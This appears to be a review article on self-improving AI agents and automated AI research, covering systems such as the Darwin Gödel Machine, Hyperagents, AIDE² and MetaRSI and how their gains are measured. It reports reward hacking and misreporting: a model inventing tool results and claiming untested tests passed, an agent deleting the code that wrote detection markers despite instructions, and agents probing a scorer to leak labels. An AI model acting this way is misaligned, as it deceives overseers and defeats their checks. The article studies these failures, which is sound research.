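When its prompt got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it listed six tests as passing, though it had run none of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a scaffold that would stop this.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold write special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted an invented call. An agent could score up to 2, with the second point depending on whether the model used real tools throughout. One agent reached 1.67 without tampering. Edits tried in its lineage included deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored 2 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an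 instruction to leave them alone. The checker then found nothing, even though the model could still invent results.

The agents couldn't read or edit the checker during this run, but they could still trick it because it relied on markers written by code they could edit. Such tricks were more common when the agents could read the checker. Keeping a scoring program out of an agent's reach is therefore not sufficient if the agent controls the evidence the program uses.

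In the main experiments, the weakness was that o1's prompt included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so o1 could have proposed changes that contained the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked through the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes improvements by following instructions that people wrote for coding and that the agents can't change. The system also depends on the benchmark testing the same skill that agents need to edit their own code. An agent that gets better at repairing programs may also get better at repairing itself, which probably wouldn't be true of one that gets better at writing poetry.

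*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. In the main experiments, the model, the scoring and the method for choosing which earlier programs to modify stay fixed.

The first meta agent had little more than an instruction to modify the code. Later ones recorded every generation's scores and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, a meta agent wrote that the latest version had accepted 94 percent of the papers it reviewed, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version, and planned stricter grounds for rejection.

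The paper-review task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Over five runs, the median score on held-out papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a human-designed reviewing agent. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the original agent scored 0 only for failing to give its answer in the required format. With the meta agent frozen, the median stayed at 0.

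A second task was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents evolved on the task of making the robot walk forward, then were tested on a held-out task, getting its body as high as possible. The evolved agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, though standing tall is an obvious solution. Their median score was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the original agent and 0.213 with a frozen meta agent.

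When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions by hand for these two tasks, it scored 59 percent and 0.348. Neither score was statistically significantly different from the new system's. On coding, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. So the clearest benefit of an editable improver was that nobody had to adapt it by hand to each new field.

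### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

All these loops use a development score to select what to keep. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest rises in such a score, along with results on other benchmarks.

The Mendel Gödel Machine can compare logs when deciding how to edit an agent's code, because a single failure can have many causes. If an agent edits the wrong file and also runs out of time, the log of that failure doesn't show which fault is worth fixing. The system can compare one agent's logs on two tasks to find a fault that recurs, or compare two agents on the same task to find what the more successful one did differently. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fixed, its score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on 60 Polyglot tasks. HGM, an earlier method that learns from one failure at a time, reached 77.9 percent with the same number of tests and edits.

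The table compares gains in percentage points on the development tasks with gains elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on the rest of Polyglot is an estimate based on its scores on the 50 tasks and on the full benchmark of 225. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

| System | Gain on development tasks | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, evolved on Polyglot | 24.0 | about 14 on the rest of Polyglot; 4.5 on SWE-bench |
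| Darwin, evolved on SWE-bench | 30.0 | 14.7 on Polyglot |
| HGM, evolved on Polyglot | 27.1 | −3.4 on SWE-bench Pro; 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual |
| Mendel, evolved on Polyglot | 42.4 | 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro; 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual |

Gains were smaller on other tasks in every case. Overfitting could explain this, but SWE-bench Pro is also much harder than Polyglot, so a better scaffold may help less there. A difference between benchmarks can't explain the first row's result on the rest of Polyglot, where the gain still fell from 24 points to about 14.

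These tests are small. The percentages for the two SWE-bench variants are consistent with sets of 60 tasks, which would mean that HGM's loss was two tasks and Mendel's gains were six and eight. The results also depend on luck in the search. When Liu and colleagues removed only the comparison between agents, their system reached 74.6 percent on Polyglot, below HGM, which compares neither agents nor tasks. Unless comparing tasks lowers scores on its own, a single run can evidently score several points too high or too low.

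A scaffold can overfit even though the model inside it learns nothing. For example, the 60 SWE-bench tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used most came from two software projects, Django and Sphinx. An edit that adds a rule of thumb that works in those projects could raise the score without helping anywhere else.

The other way is selection by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tries 99 edits that make no real difference and keeps each one that scores higher than the current version. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept 4.2 of these edits on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the last version will seem about 10 points better than the first. Real versions are tested on the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the apparent gain may be smaller. But the effect does occur in practice. In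 one system they cite, 19 of the 23 best candidates had scored higher on their first test than they averaged on later ones.

*RRSI* (2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and three universities, tries to prevent overfitting by restricting which edits the system may propose and keep, favouring mechanisms that many tasks could use. Without these restrictions, the system scored 92.8 on its development tasks, the highest of any version tested, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar benchmarks, within a point of the original scaffold. Choosing the version with the best development score would therefore have produced a scaffold that was hardly better than the original on new tasks. The 92.8 and 40.3 come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the overfitting. With the restrictions, the gains were at most 6.0 points on the development tasks and at most 4.3 on five unfamiliar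 benchmarks. The restricted scaffold also used 30 percent fewer tokens.

### 123 rounds without a success

Requiring each change to work on new tasks doesn't guarantee progress on the main task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and later GPT-6 Astra, rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot's main task, which takes about 15 steps, was to clear the top shelf of a fridge and put mustard and mayonnaise there. Each change had to fix the recorded failure it was meant for, then pass a comparison with the old code in new scenes and on a task the agent had never seen. Over several weeks and 123 rounds, changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

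One reason was a faulty test of whether the robot had reached an object. The test passed as soon as the robot reached the surface of a spherical success zone, so the agent learned to stop the robot exactly there, which is presumably not the best position for grasping.

Another problem was that the agent's vision model could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was the top shelf. The agent could write code but couldn't change what the model could recognize, so it wrote geometric rules to identify the shelf, and one skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. A version of these rules passed every test in round 36, then stopped working when the robot began to view the fridge from other positions. The system later installed models that might have identified the top shelf, but the robot's programs never called them.

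The length of the task made things worse. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅

If *p*₁ rises from 50 to 90 percent while some later step never works, the first step has improved, but *S* is still zero. Most runs failed early, so the agent had plenty of evidence about finding things and little about handling them. Almost all the accepted changes were to perception.

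The loop had one clear success, on a task where the bottles start out of the robot's view. At first the agent kept adjusting how the robot chose among similar objects it could see. After Wang corrected the test to report that no camera could see the target, the agent asked for a model that plans where to look, found a bug in it, and built a working search skill.

Wang concludes that the agent's coding ability was rarely the obstacle. A change helps only if the agent receives a correct account of the failure, if the remedy is something it can change, and if the test can detect the difference. Software projects often meet all three conditions easily, because a failed test helps locate the fault and the agent can fix it by writing more code. In the kitchen, people had to repair the testing system about twice for every change the agent got accepted. This was a single long run without a control,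 so it can't show how often such loops fail.

A smaller robot experiment also produced little improvement. In *JustRUA* (2026), an agent spent five rounds building a library of robot skills. The library did slightly better on the tasks the agent had practised, but no better than the default setup on the evaluation tasks.

### More attempts for the same money

A gain on held-out tasks shows that the final scaffold, using the same model, is better than the original at tasks the loop didn't use. The Darwin and Mendel systems both achieved this useful improvement, but it doesn't show that another run would do as well. Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sample that call their own systems recursively self-improving, only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results outside development.

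It also does not establish that the loop was a good use of the money. The obvious alternative is to give the original agent more attempts at each task, but only 37 percent of the 90 studies compare their loop with any other method on an equal budget.

The full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task, so the same money would have bought roughly 3,800 attempts, or 19 for each of the 200 test tasks. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right one, and the agent can't use the benchmark's hidden tests for that. The evolved agent has the same problem, because it also makes several attempts and has a model choose among them. Part of its gain may come from these extra attempts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared it with other search methods and with human-built agents, but not with the original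 agent given the same number of attempts and the same model to choose among them.

Even if extra attempts worked as well on those 200 tasks, the loop could still be cheaper because it is paid for once, while extra attempts add a cost to every new task. Over 10,000 tasks, the loop's $22,000 cost comes to $2.20 per task, less than half the price of one more attempt. The saving is smaller if the evolved agent costs more to run, as the better agents in this experiment did.

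## Whether a system gets better at improving itself

The $22,000 run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a better coding agent. If that agent were also better at producing its own successor, the next round would achieve more for the same money. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of improvement, but a rising benchmark score can't confirm it. The score may rise simply because the system tries many variations and keeps the best, without getting any better at producing them.

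Researchers define "recursive" differently. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls a loop recursive if the changes it keeps alter how the system makes its next improvement, whether or not they make that process better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask the harder question of whether the system has become better at improving itself, and work out which experiments could answer it.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

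Papers on self-improvement make five different claims. Every held-out test in the table also needs a grader that doesn't make the same errors as the judge inside the self-improvement loop.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | Held-out scores for both, with equal budgets |
| Accumulating gains | The system keeps improving from round to round | Scores on the same held-out test after each round |
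| Repeatable gains | Another run of the loop would also produce a gain | Two or more full runs from the same start, each with a held-out test |
| Better improver | A later improver gets more out of a given system than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to identical systems with equal budgets, and a held-out test of the results |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | A series of such comparisons, with the total cost |

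A loop can meet some of these standards without meeting the higher ones. Every run might end with a gain even though scores dip along the way, and an improver might get better while its products barely change because they already score near the maximum. A loop whose improver never changes can still meet the first three standards, and many useful systems work this way.

Even accumulation can fail after a good start. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data, which did best after two rounds. A third cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. They also cite MedForge-RSI, a detector of faked medical images, whose developers found that the best result from a single run often didn't recur when they repeated the run.

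### Gains from a loop that improves nothing

The 4.2 edits that a loop accepts on average out of 99 useless ones come from a short calculation. The loop scores the starting system and each edited version, so it has 100 scores that differ only by luck. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has to be the highest of three scores, the third the highest of four, and the last the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted edits is therefore

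1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The version that survives has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, where the standard error is the typical size of the luck in one score. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each one. Then

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 5 percentage points

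apparent gain = 2.51 × 5 ≈ 12.5 percentage points

The loop's development score rises on average from 50 to 62.5 percent, although the agent is no better than before and its average gain on a fair test with new tasks is zero.

The score would also rise quickly and then level off, because the first 25 edits account for 2.9 of the expected acceptances and the other 74 for only 1.3. A system that was really improving itself would produce much the same curve as it ran out of easy improvements.

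The apparent gain is smaller when some tasks are reliably easy for the agent and others reliably hard. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, every version scores exactly 50 percent and the loop accepts none of them. If it solves half the tasks 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, the standard error is 3 points and the apparent gain is about 7.5. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat their result as a reference point, not an estimate for any real system.

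Researchers can measure the spurious gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, so that the system has nothing to learn from. They can also use a stricter rule for accepting changes. In one set of experiments that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a rule called REUSE cut the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7 percent under existing methods to zero.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI. An inner agent edits code to raise its score on tasks such as training a model, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 changes. The system accepted seven of them, and the inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

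The three runs accepted 4.3 changes on average, almost exactly as many as a useless loop would accept, so that number is no evidence that the changes helped. Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent, version 85, beat the starting agent on all four. It also matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

This supports the claim that the product got better. It is less certain that the improvements accumulated, because the earlier version 47 did better than version 85 on two of the four benchmarks. The run also can't show that the improver got better, because the outer agent was the engineers' own agent throughout.

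### A grader with the same faults as the judge

A held-out test can still inherit the consistent errors of the loop's judge, and the size of the effect depends on the final grader. Suppose the judge inside the loop gives undeserved credit for long answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that, on average,

apparent gain = real gain + λ × (rise in undeserved credit)

where λ measures how far the final grader shares the judge's error. Say the loop accepts ten changes that each lengthen the answers and earn one undeserved point, while quality stays the same. If a program that checks the answers does the final grading, λ is 0 and the test shows no gain. If the same judge does it, λ is 1 and the test shows a gain of ten points. A different model that overrates length half as much would show five.

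Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a small λ, since even the mixed panel in Zhou's experiment accepted many wrong answers. Measuring λ in a given case requires comparing the judge with a check whose errors are unrelated, such as running the code or asking experts.

In several systems, whether results appeared to improve depended on the grader. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, agents and their graders evolve together, and the panel that scores the results includes the system's own grader. Without that grader, the evolved proof-writing agent no longer outscored one designed by people, with 4.03 against 4.08. In MASS, a single model is the agent, the evaluator and the optimizer. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks that check answers by running code fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

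When a self-improvement loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Rising scores may mean only that the judge has become more lenient.

### A better improver or an easier start

When a loop gains little in its first round and a lot in its second, the improver may have got better between the rounds, or the system it was working on may have become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that it is impossible to tell from the run alone which happened, even if perfect tests confirm both gains.

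In one example, two systems, A and B, both score zero. The self-improvement loop applies the earlier improver to A, which raises A's score by 0.1, and then applies the later improver to B, which raises B's score by 0.8. The larger second gain has at least two possible explanations.

| | Earlier improver on A | Later improver on A | Earlier improver on B | Later improver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
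| Gains if only the system matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gains if only the improver matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gains observed in the run | 0.1 | not tried | not tried | 0.8 |

Both explanations predict exactly what the run shows. They disagree only about the two combinations that the loop never tried.

Two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve. An agent that failed only on answer format, like the first paper reviewer in Hyperagents, could score much higher after one small repair, while an agent that couldn't judge papers at all would need much more work. A large gain may therefore come from an easy repair rather than a better improver. Gains also usually shrink as a system approaches a perfect score, so an improver can be getting better even while its gains get smaller.

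In symbols, let *g*(*S*, *I*) be the average gain when improver *I* works on system *S*. A run reveals *g*(*S*₀, *I*₀), *g*(*S*₁, *I*₁), *g*(*S*₂, *I*₂) and so on. To find out whether *I*₁ is better than *I*₀, we need

*g*(*S*₁, *I*₁) − *g*(*S*₁, *I*₀)

and the second term never occurs in the run. Repeating the loop doesn't supply it if each system always comes with the same improver. (If chance sometimes pairs a system with a different improver, repeated runs can help.)

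A same-start comparison, also called a swap test, compares improvers directly by giving each one a copy of *S*₁ and the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen-improver test shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It can't show which improver would do better with the same system, because the two runs soon have different systems to work on.

The two copies have to be identical except for the improver. One experiment in Hyperagents moves an evolved improver to a new field, but it also moves the evolved task agent, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count it as a same-start comparison.

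### What same-start comparisons have found

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result on coding and science tasks. Its system improves a model with 35 billion weights by generating training data, editing the scaffold and training the weights. A scheduler chooses the order of these changes and can revise the instructions for each kind. After each full round (called a "term"), another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions based on what worked. The same model fills all these roles.

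After the first term, the original improver and the updated improver each worked on a copy of the improved system. The original raised its copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised its copy's by 7.2. These gains are averages over five runs and four benchmarks. The updated improver did better on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

An improver that gets 50% more out of the same system on the same budget has become better at improving it. The equal budgets don't include the resources used to update the improver, which Tan and colleagues account for separately. The agent that updates the improver also never changes, so the improver gets better through a fixed procedure.

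Both paths then continued to a fifth term. The path with updates gained 26.2 points in total and the path without them gained 20.7, and the difference grew every term. The gains on each path were shrinking, however, so the growing difference does not show that improvement was compounding.

| Gain in points | Without updates to the improver | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
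| All five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Both improvers started from the same system only in the second term. By the fifth, the system on the path with updates was better, and so probably harder to improve. That path's lead in the fifth term was only 0.7 points, but we can't tell whether the improver's advantage had shrunk or the task had become harder. To test for compounding, Tan and colleagues would have to give both improvers copies of the same system at the start of each later term too.

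*Sivia* (2026) reports a larger advantage in a field where results are harder to check. Sivia learns to draw visual overviews by revising a written skill, and it also learns to improve the updater that makes the revisions. Starting from the same skill and list of findings, the learned updater produced a skill that scored 91.46, compared with 81.56 for the original updater. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.46 to 13.44 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of incorrect relations in the drawings fell from 104 to 47.

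An older experiment shows that the result can depend on the model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program that serves as the improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the program asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so it can take itself as the input:

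next improver = current improver applied to the current improver

Measuring whether a system gets better at improving itself requires a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored each improver by the average score of the solutions it produced. The test problem was to find which of ten bits determine a label when some of the example labels are wrong. Each improver started from the same initial solution, and the final scores came from problems not used to guide the changes.

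The average score rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, a smaller open model. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3 percent. One method GPT-3.5 produced gave each line of code a small chance of being replaced at random. This often left a short solution intact but damaged the improver, which is longer. The damaged improver then has to produce the next one, so errors can build up just as improvements can.

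An improver that GPT-4 had evolved on this problem also beat the original on five new kinds of problem, by 1.5 to 53.9 points. So it had become better at improving ordinary programs in general, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make it better at improving itself. They also say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. Today's models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the failures with weak models may matter less now.

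AIDE² did not settle whether a system gets better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues compared two agents in the outer role, version 47 of the inner agent and the engineers' agent that had driven the original run. Each drove three runs of 50 steps, all starting with version 47 as the inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. Runs driven by version 47 got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, and those driven by the engineers' agent after about 40, which could mean that version 47 improves agents faster. But the results varied too much across runs for three per agent to show this reliably, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

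They call this comparison the ignition test because they expect self-improvement to speed up only if each new agent is better at running the loop than the agent that produced it. A tie with the product of two years' engineering would be impressive, since version 47 descends from a deliberately stripped-down agent. But they didn't try that stripped-down agent in the outer role, so the experiment can't show whether version 47 became better at improving agents than its ancestor.

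### How often researchers run these tests

To find out how common each kind of evidence is, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the titles and abstracts of preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the start of September. They then excluded surveys, pure theory and other papers in which no improvement loop had been run. Of the 114 that remained, 90 describe their own system or loop as recursive self-improvement.

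| Claim | Evidence counted | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulating gains | Tests beyond the development tasks, across rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| Repeatable gains | Such tests of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | A same-start comparison with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |

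The census has no figure for compounding. The four studies in the last row are MetaRSI, Sivia, STOP and MASS. AIDE² isn't among them because its developers don't claim to have produced a system that is better at making improvements.

Most of the 26 studies ran some comparison involving the improver. Three made a same-start comparison without stating that the budgets were equal, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Nine did something else, such as freezing the judge, and three reported no comparison. The new process did better in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, and STOP had mixed results. We can't tell from the census whether new improvers nearly always help or researchers mostly publish the comparisons that turn out well.

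The percentages are less exact than they look. An AI assistant read the papers and proposed every code (entry in the dataset). A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who didn't know which answers were whose, sided with the human in 174 of those disagreements.

In the corrected sample, 45 percent of self-described recursive systems had a test on unused tasks, rather than 60 percent, and 14 percent had tests of repeated runs, rather than 22 percent. The census therefore probably overstates how rigorous product testing is, although the corrected figures are also imprecise because the sample contains only 22 such systems. No human checked the codes for most of the other papers. The count of 4 out of 26 is more reliable because an independent coder went through all the improver comparisons.

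The phrase search also missed work that uses other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement that another survey had selected, 18 of which were not in their search results. The pattern was similar. Nine of the 20 tested on unused tasks, and five tested repeated runs. Of the eight that claimed a better improver, only STOP made a matched comparison from the same starting point.

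The census counts only the comparisons that papers report, so researchers may have run others, and an untested improver may still have got better. One reason tests are missing is the computing time they need. The ignition test took six runs of 50 steps each, and halving the uncertainty in its result would take four times as many runs, or 24. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for about 100 steps. At that pace, 24 runs would take roughly three months if done one after another.

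## AI systems doing AI research

In the same-start comparisons, people chose the score that the improvers worked towards. An AI system that developed its own successors would also have to decide what is worth improving and how to measure it. Dividing a research project into six steps helps show how much of this work AI systems can do. The table follows two projects through these steps. One aims to train a small language model in less time, and the other to build an alarm that goes off when a model becomes less accurate because its incoming data have changed.

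| Step | Faster training | An alarm for falling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Settled in advance | Settle what the alarm should detect, and why it matters |
| Form a hypothesis | A different training schedule will save time | Some signal inside the model changes when its accuracy falls |
| Write the code | Edit the training program | Build the alarm |
| Run experiments | Train the model several times | Try the alarm on many sets of data |
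| Judge the results | Compare the times, allowing for luck | Decide whether the data are realistic and the evidence strong enough |
| Decide what to try next | Keep the change or drop it | Refine the alarm, test it harder, or start again with another idea |

Results in the first project can be judged mostly by timing them. In the second, the researcher has to decide what counts as good evidence, and a bad decision may go unnoticed. Most tests of AI systems as researchers use projects with a score, because a program can grade them.

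### Improving a given number

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. People supply a starting program and code that scores any version of it. The system then repeats a loop that Google Cloud describes.

1. Several language models propose changes to the programs found so far.
2. The scoring code runs each new program and grades it.
3. An evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to combine or change further.
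4. The models receive the scores and write the next set.

AlphaEvolve produced a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made a kernel, a small routine that runs on the chips, 23 percent faster. Google uses this kernel to train its Gemini models, and the speedup cut their training time by 1 percent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of training time to begin with, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had also achieved a 20 percent cut in the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request.

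AlphaEvolve made real savings on systems that skilled engineers had already worked on. But people chose each problem and wrote the code that scored the solutions, so AlphaEvolve did only the searching for solutions.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun can be used to compare AI agents' ideas with people's. Contestants use eight graphics chips to train a model with 124 million weights as fast as they can to a set level of accuracy at predicting text. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a person together.

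METR also rated how deep each idea was, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. The deepest include Muon, a method of updating weights that developers later used in much larger models. None of the agents' four ideas were rated deep, but neither were most of the recent human ideas. One agent noticed that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. The record doesn't show how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed first.

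In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the contest itself, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Based partly on interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimates that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to gain 1 percent. At that rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4 percent. The estimate is very rough, and if each 1 percent gain by a person actually costs $10,000, Opus 4.8 achieved more for the money than people would have.

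The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some were too closely fitted to the contest, such as freezing part of the network once it had almost reached the target.

Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three runs.

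None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most had similar ideas, but the best agents were better at judging results. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after changing something else. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. So when there is a number to improve, the best agents can also judge noisy results and decide sensibly what to try next.

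### Designing training data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to the everyday work of developing a model. An agent designs training data for a model with 35 billion weights, a fixed program trains the model on it, and the agent sees the score and revises the data. Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training per run. The model the agent finally chose beat the original in 20 of the 24 runs. On the bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best run raised the score from 12 to 46 percent.

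Revising the data helped less reliably. A later attempt beat the first in 14 runs. Of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78 percent) ended on a lower score and five tied their best. The 78 percent figure overstates the problem because no run can end above its own best score, and an agent that stops when its changes no longer help will always end after its best attempt. It can still submit its best version.

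More worryingly, no later attempt beat the first in 10 of the 24 runs. A typical run had four or five attempts, so if the feedback had made no difference, the first would have come out best by chance in roughly six runs. The revisions may therefore have been slightly worse on average than the first attempts, though 24 runs are too few to be sure. The final scores also come from the same tasks used to choose the model, not from a held-out test.

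In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.6 designed training data for a copy of itself. The original model scored 33 percent, while the best of seven attempts scored 22 percent. That attempt used a single short example and was meant to leave the model almost unchanged, so it should have scored close to 33 percent. The drop was due either to luck or to something in the setup other than the data.

### Agents that outdid two researchers

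Anthropic got a far larger gain in April 2026 on a problem from AI safety. If people one day have to train models that know more than they do, some of the answers they train them on will be wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, imitated this with two small models. The weaker one labels examples, with many mistakes, and the stronger one trains on those labels. The aim is to make the stronger model as accurate as if it had trained on correct labels:

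gap recovered = (accuracy reached − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a strong model that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

In an experiment on training a strong model with a weak model's labels, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. They recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the labels that the weak model was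 most confident about, then on all of them.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is a development score. Some abused this by changing their answer to a single example and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen this trick or several others, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to an Anthropic account quoted in Clark's *Import AI 454* (2026), the agents' best method, after some retuning, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been due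 to chance.

People also helped with the hypotheses by giving each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress.

### Two questions without a score

Open-ended research needs a different kind of grader, and peer review is the obvious choice. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from the first idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The Brighter Side News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* adds that the researchers picked the three papers they submitted and that none met the standard of the main conference. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted.

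Peer review is erratic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, writes its own paper, and is graded by the original authors. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build the alarm in the table above for models that work with tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits, and extra computing power for experiments on each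 question. The original authors rejected both of Claude's papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6.

The agents did well in the middle steps. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents read the literature, wrote the code, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve.

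The agents misjudged their results. The alarm agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly based on artificial data, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside such a model would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since six failed approaches don't show that a seventh would fail. The personality agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours.

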